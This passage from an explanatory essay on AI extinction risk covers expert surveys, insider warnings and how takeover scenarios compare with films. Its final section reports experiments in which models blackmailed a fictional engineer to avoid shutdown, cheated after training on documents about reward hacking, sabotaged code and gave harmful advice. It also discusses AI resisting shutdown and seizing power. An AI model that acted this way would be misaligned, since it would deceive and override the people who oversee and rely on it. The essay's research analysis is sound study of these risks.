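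The second question asked about the same outcome, but only if it happened because people couldn't control advanced AI. The median was higher, at 10%, and so was the mean, at 19.4%. These answers are inconsistent, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome. The groups were large enough that the difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. The inconsistency resembles the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland, in that naming a cause makes an outcome seem more likely.

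Some researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect disaster. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

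In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to the concern that researchers worried about AI were more likely to take the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good response to the concern about bias, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

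AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and later described the results as "coming soon".

### Safety leaders and superforecasters

In February 2026 the organisers of a conference on existential risk asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

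One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared particular views, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same group. An organiser replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos, but this doesn't address the complaint about who was invited. People who think AI is safe rarely make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, so a survey of those who do will always produce high estimates of the risk.

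Of the 59 participants, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, but on average participants slightly favoured less work on takeover by misaligned AI. This isn't good evidence that they considered misaligned AI less dangerous, because they may have thought that work on misaligned AI already received more of the available money and staff.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters made predictions, read one another's arguments and had several chances to revise their predictions. The median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Even excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

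### What researchers worry about unprompted

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into categories (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
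| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Manipulation | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. They also found that 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

These answers are compatible with those AI Impacts received. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about job losses, because job losses seem almost certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The open question can show what researchers are thinking about, but not how likely they think extinction is.

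Most people invited to either survey did not take part. O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4.3% of the people they invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.

### Why the numbers differ

| People asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
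| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put almost the same question as AI Impacts to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

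The estimates also depend on which event the question describes. The safety leaders' figure includes futures in which people survive without power, and their question didn't mention AI, so the figure also covers disasters with other causes. If the whole 25% came from AI takeovers, and about a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt thinks, the chance of extinction would be about 6%. That is only twice the tournament experts' figure, whereas the original numbers differed by a factor of eight. One safety leader commented that they put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

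A question's time limit should also affect the estimates. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to more than 50% by 2100. Yet the AI researchers' median estimate was 5% whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years. They may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may have used 5% as a convenient way to say "unlikely but possible".

### What the experts disagree about

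*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose opinions fell into two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to think future AI will have no goals of its own and that people can turn it off if it misbehaves. Experts in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

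The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help. But the correlation could also arise because people who find the danger plausible go on to read about it, in which case their greater knowledge isn't evidence that the danger is real. Only about ten of the 111 experts were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

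Still, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought people exaggerated those risks.

*Why They Disagree* looks for the source of the disagreement in podcast interviews. It uses language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The speakers mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about what AI can do now or whether extinction would be bad.

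Yann LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks new techniques will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a fault. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, according to Axios.

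Evidence could in principle settle much of this. For example, researchers could test whether an AI assistant protects people from a more capable manipulator. It is much harder to test safely whether anyone could recover from a failure to control a superintelligence.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him, put the probability of this above 10% within ten years, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

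Others went further. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years. Williams assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, and Irving gave no date, so their figures aren't directly comparable with each other or with Hubinger's. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

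Coxon gave few details of how AI would kill anyone. He warned that it would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (Fortune, 2026). In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) criticised him for offering no proof and no examples of negligence that regulators could act on. Other critics accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem more powerful and to invite regulation that would favour them.

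Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had less reason than most to exaggerate. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. For example, Newport recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he heard in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement.

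People inside AI companies see models before the public does, so their alarm deserves some weight. But when several colleagues agree, their opinions aren't independent, because they see the same results and discuss them with one another. Some may also have joined these companies because they were already worried about AI.

Coxon's post received more than 100 million views, while Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 received 6.1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes part of the difference to growing public anger about data centres. It also describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

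Politicians responded quickly. The American senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The surveys may not be comparable, but a rise in support for slowing down would be unsurprising after three years of rapid progress.

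### How far to trust the forecasts

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and waiting won't produce a useful one. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade and another gives 1%. If people survive the decade, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the second by only about 52% to 48%.

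Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and they have often underestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This record is a reason to distrust very low estimates that depend on AI progressing slowly. It helps little in judging what a superintelligence would do, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

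Answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some people in which year machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. If wording can double a forecast about technology, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction probably means very little. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

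Collecting more opinions helps only if they are partly independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The models had learned from much of the same human writing, so their answers probably reflect what people have already said about the risk.

AI Impacts argues that even rough guesses are useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Rough guesses can also support some decisions. The superforecasters' 0.38% is the lowest median of any group here, but for a population of 8.2 billion it still means about 31 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of spending on safety research. A drastic measure such as halting AI development for decades is harder to judge, because it might be worthwhile at 25% but not at 0.38%, and the surveys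 can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

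## How the scenarios compare with films and novels

Many people know the idea of an AI takeover from films rather than from researchers. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 American poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Some critics argue that because a takeover sounds like a film, nobody should take it seriously.

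### Six stories about machines in control

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about a company that manufactures artificial workers. Robots take over most work, people stop having children, and governments arm the robots to fight wars. After a scientist makes some of them more human, the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands. But somebody has burned the only instructions for making robots, so they face extinction too, until two of them fall in love.

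In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. By 2029 the survivors are winning, so Skynet sends a machine that looks human back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

*Ex Machina* (2014) is about manipulation. The head of a technology company asks a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether Ava, a robot he has built, is conscious. Ava convinces Caleb she is attracted to him, and he helps her escape. She and another robot kill their maker, and she leaves Caleb locked in the house.

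Two of the stories describe machines ruling over living people. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer complete control of its nuclear missiles. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, launches missiles when the two governments cut the link between the machines, and then orders humanity to obey. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots arrive in a town, instructed to serve people and guard them from harm. They work for free, replace everyone from police officers to bank clerks, ban anything dangerous, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

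The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) keep people in pods as a source of energy and feed them a simulation of ordinary life so that they don't notice. A few people have escaped and are fighting back.

None of these stories is mainly about expropriation. *With Folded Hands* comes closest, because the robots' free labour ruins the main character's business.

### Feature by feature

| | Motive | Consciousness | Bodies | Visibility | Length of fight | Outcome |
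|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Resentment of human masters | Humanlike feelings lead to the revolt | Artificial people | Open revolt | Short | Robots kill all but one person |
| *The Terminator* | Removing a threat | A sudden awakening | Missiles, then robot soldiers | Surprise attack, then open war | Decades | People are winning |
| *Ex Machina* | Escape | Central to the plot | One humanlike robot | Hidden | About a week | The AI wins |
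| *Colossus* | Preventing war | Hardly matters | Computers and missiles | Open threats | Short | The AI rules |
| *With Folded Hands* | Protecting people | Hardly matters | Robot servants | Open, and welcome at first | Almost no fight | The robots rule |
| *The Matrix* | Energy | Taken for granted | Robots and simulated people | Hidden from the captives | Generations | Undecided when the film ends |
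| Research scenarios | Usually indifference | Not required | Software, hired people and industry | Usually hidden until late | Short, or no open fight | The AI usually wins |

Most of these stories give their machines a motive other than a sudden hatred of people, although critics often complain that films rely on it. A soldier in *The Terminator* explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat, and in the 1991 sequel it attacks after its operators try to switch it off. This is close to the self-preservation that instrumental convergence predicts. Colossus and Williamson's robots also act without a grudge, pursuing goals that people gave them.

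A better criticism is that the machines in fiction care too much about people, whom they want to punish, protect, rule or use. The AI in Thompson's example wants zinc, and people matter to it only because they own the zinc.

An AI wouldn't need to be conscious to take over, but consciousness gives a story a turning point, such as the moment Skynet becomes self-aware in the *Terminator* films. Even in *Ex Machina*, where Caleb's task is to find out whether Ava has feelings, her plan to escape would work just as well if she had none.

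Humanoid soldiers are the least plausible feature of the Terminator films. An AI that could design a pathogen or pay people to work for it would have little need for them. It would eventually need robots to repair power lines and run factories. By starting a nuclear war, Skynet would probably have destroyed much of the industry it depended on.

### Why films need a war that people can win

A plot needs an opponent the audience can see and a struggle that either side might win. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asks when the reader last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. He thinks this could be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. People see many stories about heroes and few about sudden extinction, so they may come to see the first as realistic and the second as far-fetched, which Bostrom calls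 "good-story bias".

Writers have to make a powerful machine surprisingly bad at killing to keep the fight going. In *The Terminator*, Skynet can build a time machine, but it sends only one assassin to kill a waitress, and the assassin fails. If a superintelligence prepared in secret and released a disease everywhere at once, the heroes would have no chance to fight back.

Books and plays can end badly more easily than expensive films can, but this isn't a strict rule. *Colossus* ends with the computer in charge, and Bostrom names *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as exceptions.

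### What fiction got wrong and right

*The Matrix* has the weakest premise of the six. Its machines use people as a source of energy, but a human body can't give off more energy than it gets from food, so the machines would do better to burn the food. One character mentions that the machines also have a form of nuclear fusion, so they would hardly need the people. Thompson's argument that a ruler would spare productive people wouldn't apply to these captives, because they produce no net energy.

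*Ex Machina* portrays Ava's escape more convincingly than her creation. One man builds her almost alone in a remote house, whereas real AI companies need thousands of people and huge data centres. But her builder's real test is whether she can use Caleb to get out, so the film is a version of Yudkowsky's AI box game with a robot instead of a text chat.

Other stories anticipated parts of the research by decades. Colossus follows its instruction to prevent war by threatening to kill anyone who disobeys it. Williamson's robots protect people so thoroughly that life is no longer worth living, which closely resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about an AI that cares about people in the wrong way. The robots' inventor tries to stop them and fails, because he designed them to resist human interference. Bostrom similarly argues that almost any AI would have reason to protect its goals from change.

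*With Folded Hands* also shows machines making themselves indispensable before anyone thinks of resisting. They offer a better service at a lower price, as AI does in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Colossus's alliance with the Soviet computer resembles the secret deal between American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027*. The robots in *R.U.R.* kill the people who know how to make more of them, a mistake that Cotra's work on self-sufficient AI describes.

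These similarities don't independently confirm the scenarios, because researchers read science fiction. When Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

### Research scenarios are stories too

*AI 2027* has a named villain, a race against a foreign rival and a committee whose single decision determines which of two endings follows. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, Sable makes its plan in one night while the company's staff suspect nothing. Real institutions usually make many small decisions, and people often don't notice which ones mattered until years later.

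The AI in these scenarios also tends to have the good luck that heroes have in films. Sable's important plans work, and the people who might have stopped it are too late. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than a person, but it would still face broken equipment, missing information and people who behave unexpectedly for no good reason.

Christiano's account of an economy that AI already runs has no main character and no clear beginning. Those gaps would make it a poor film, but they are no reason to think it less likely than the story of Sable.

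### "That's just science fiction"

H. G. Wells wrote about a Martian invasion in 1898 and about aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" in 1914. Only the bombs became possible. To predict that, readers would have needed to know about physics and about Mars. The fact that both ideas appeared in novels would not have helped them.

A scenario's resemblance to a film matters if the film is someone's only reason for believing in a takeover. A person who expects robots with red eyes because of *The Terminator* has no evidence for them. But someone who expects an AI to resist being switched off because staying on would help it achieve its goals has given an argument, and critics need to find a fault in it.

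A film can also be right about a danger and wrong about its details. *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* uses the example of *Contagion* (2011), whose makers consulted a scientist who helped eradicate smallpox. In the film, a new virus kills 25–30% of the people it infects, often within two days, and society almost collapses. COVID-19 spread around the world nine years later but killed roughly 1% or fewer of those infected. Dismissing pandemics as film plots would have been a much worse mistake than taking the film's death rate literally.

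A few accurate predictions in fiction don't show that the others will come true, because fiction has described far more disasters than have happened. A scenario also isn't realistic just because it is too dull to film. Bostrom suggests that correcting for good-story bias might raise the total probability of existential catastrophe, but it could also lower it, because a future in which nothing terrible happens would make a dull film too.

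Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a war with machines, 5% to a quiet extinction and 65% to no disaster. If films have made war seem twice as likely to them as it should seem, the person needs to halve the 30% and then scale all three numbers to add up to 100%. That gives about 18% for war, 6% for quiet extinction and 76% for no disaster. Quiet extinction becomes slightly more likely, but the total risk falls from 35% to 24%.

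### How films affect what people believe

Science fiction seems to influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or technology. When asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many described scenes from films, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare and education. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so these images reach people who don't seek them out.

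The students rarely treated the films as predictions, and more often thought that milder versions of the same problems could happen. The students were few, young and educated, so other groups might respond differently.

Larger studies have found no simple effect on attitudes either. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed the same Americans more than once. Following technology news predicted changes in their support for AI, but watching science fiction did so only in combination with other factors. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which support was lowest among people who saw pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet and also read about AI getting out of control. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to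 2025, likewise concludes that the effect on the public depends heavily on context.

These studies measured support for AI, so they provide little evidence about belief in a takeover. Films may still mislead people about what to look for. Someone expecting armed robots might not worry about an AI that was quietly gaining control of companies and computer networks.

### Can stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

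Language models first learn by predicting vast amounts of text, which includes science fiction and research on AI risk. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, who had earlier worked on the power-seeking theorems, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a model trained on many accounts of AI turning against people might learn to predict that AI will do so, and then behave that way itself. Turner told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

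An early experiment partly supported him. In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on invented documents which stated that Claude often cheats to get a high score but gave no examples of cheating. The largest model's rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents stating that Claude never cheats reduced it to 3.5%. More realistic training afterwards removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with tests.

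AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had a stake in whether stories about misaligned AI could make models misaligned, since its scenario might become training data. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) argued that later training shapes a model much more than the text it is first trained on, and that one more story among thousands makes almost no difference.

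Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The documents about AI added to the training text covered only some of these situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
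|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't extend to other situations, while adding good examples had a large effect that did. After both models were trained further to be helpful and safe, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

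The added documents included news articles and research papers as well as science fiction, and the filter also removed factual writing about AI, so the study didn't test the effect of fiction alone. Using only stories about good AI gave much worse results than using the mixed documents, perhaps because most of a story is about other things.

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that the documents still affected answers to similar questions. But after the model was trained to reason through difficult problems, the documents made no consistent difference in realistic conversations or tasks. In one test, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AI.

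Two months later, Anthropic reported evidence that stories can affect how AI models behave. In earlier tests, its models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and hadn't prepared the models to act on their own. In dramatic situations, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned, most likely from science fiction, about how AI behaves in stories. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were playing another character.

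In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about admirable AI, and the improvement lasted through later training. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical problems worked even better than the stories. These results don't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, since the researchers didn't train a model without science fiction.

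According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Fictional characters can influence a model even if they aren't machines. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for help. In 100 of them, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Models also copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones. If this holds for ordinary fiction, models might learn more harmful behavior from Williamson's polite robots than from the Terminator.

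These experiments suggest that hostile stories have a modest effect, which good later training can usually outweigh but which may reappear in situations the training didn't cover. They also weaken one kind of evidence for takeover. If Claude resorted to blackmail because the test read like a thriller, it may have been imitating a character rather than working out for itself that staying switched on would help it achieve its goal. But an AI with real power could do just as much harm by imitation, and removing every story about hostile AI wouldn't remove the danger, because a superintelligence could discover the advantages of power on its own.
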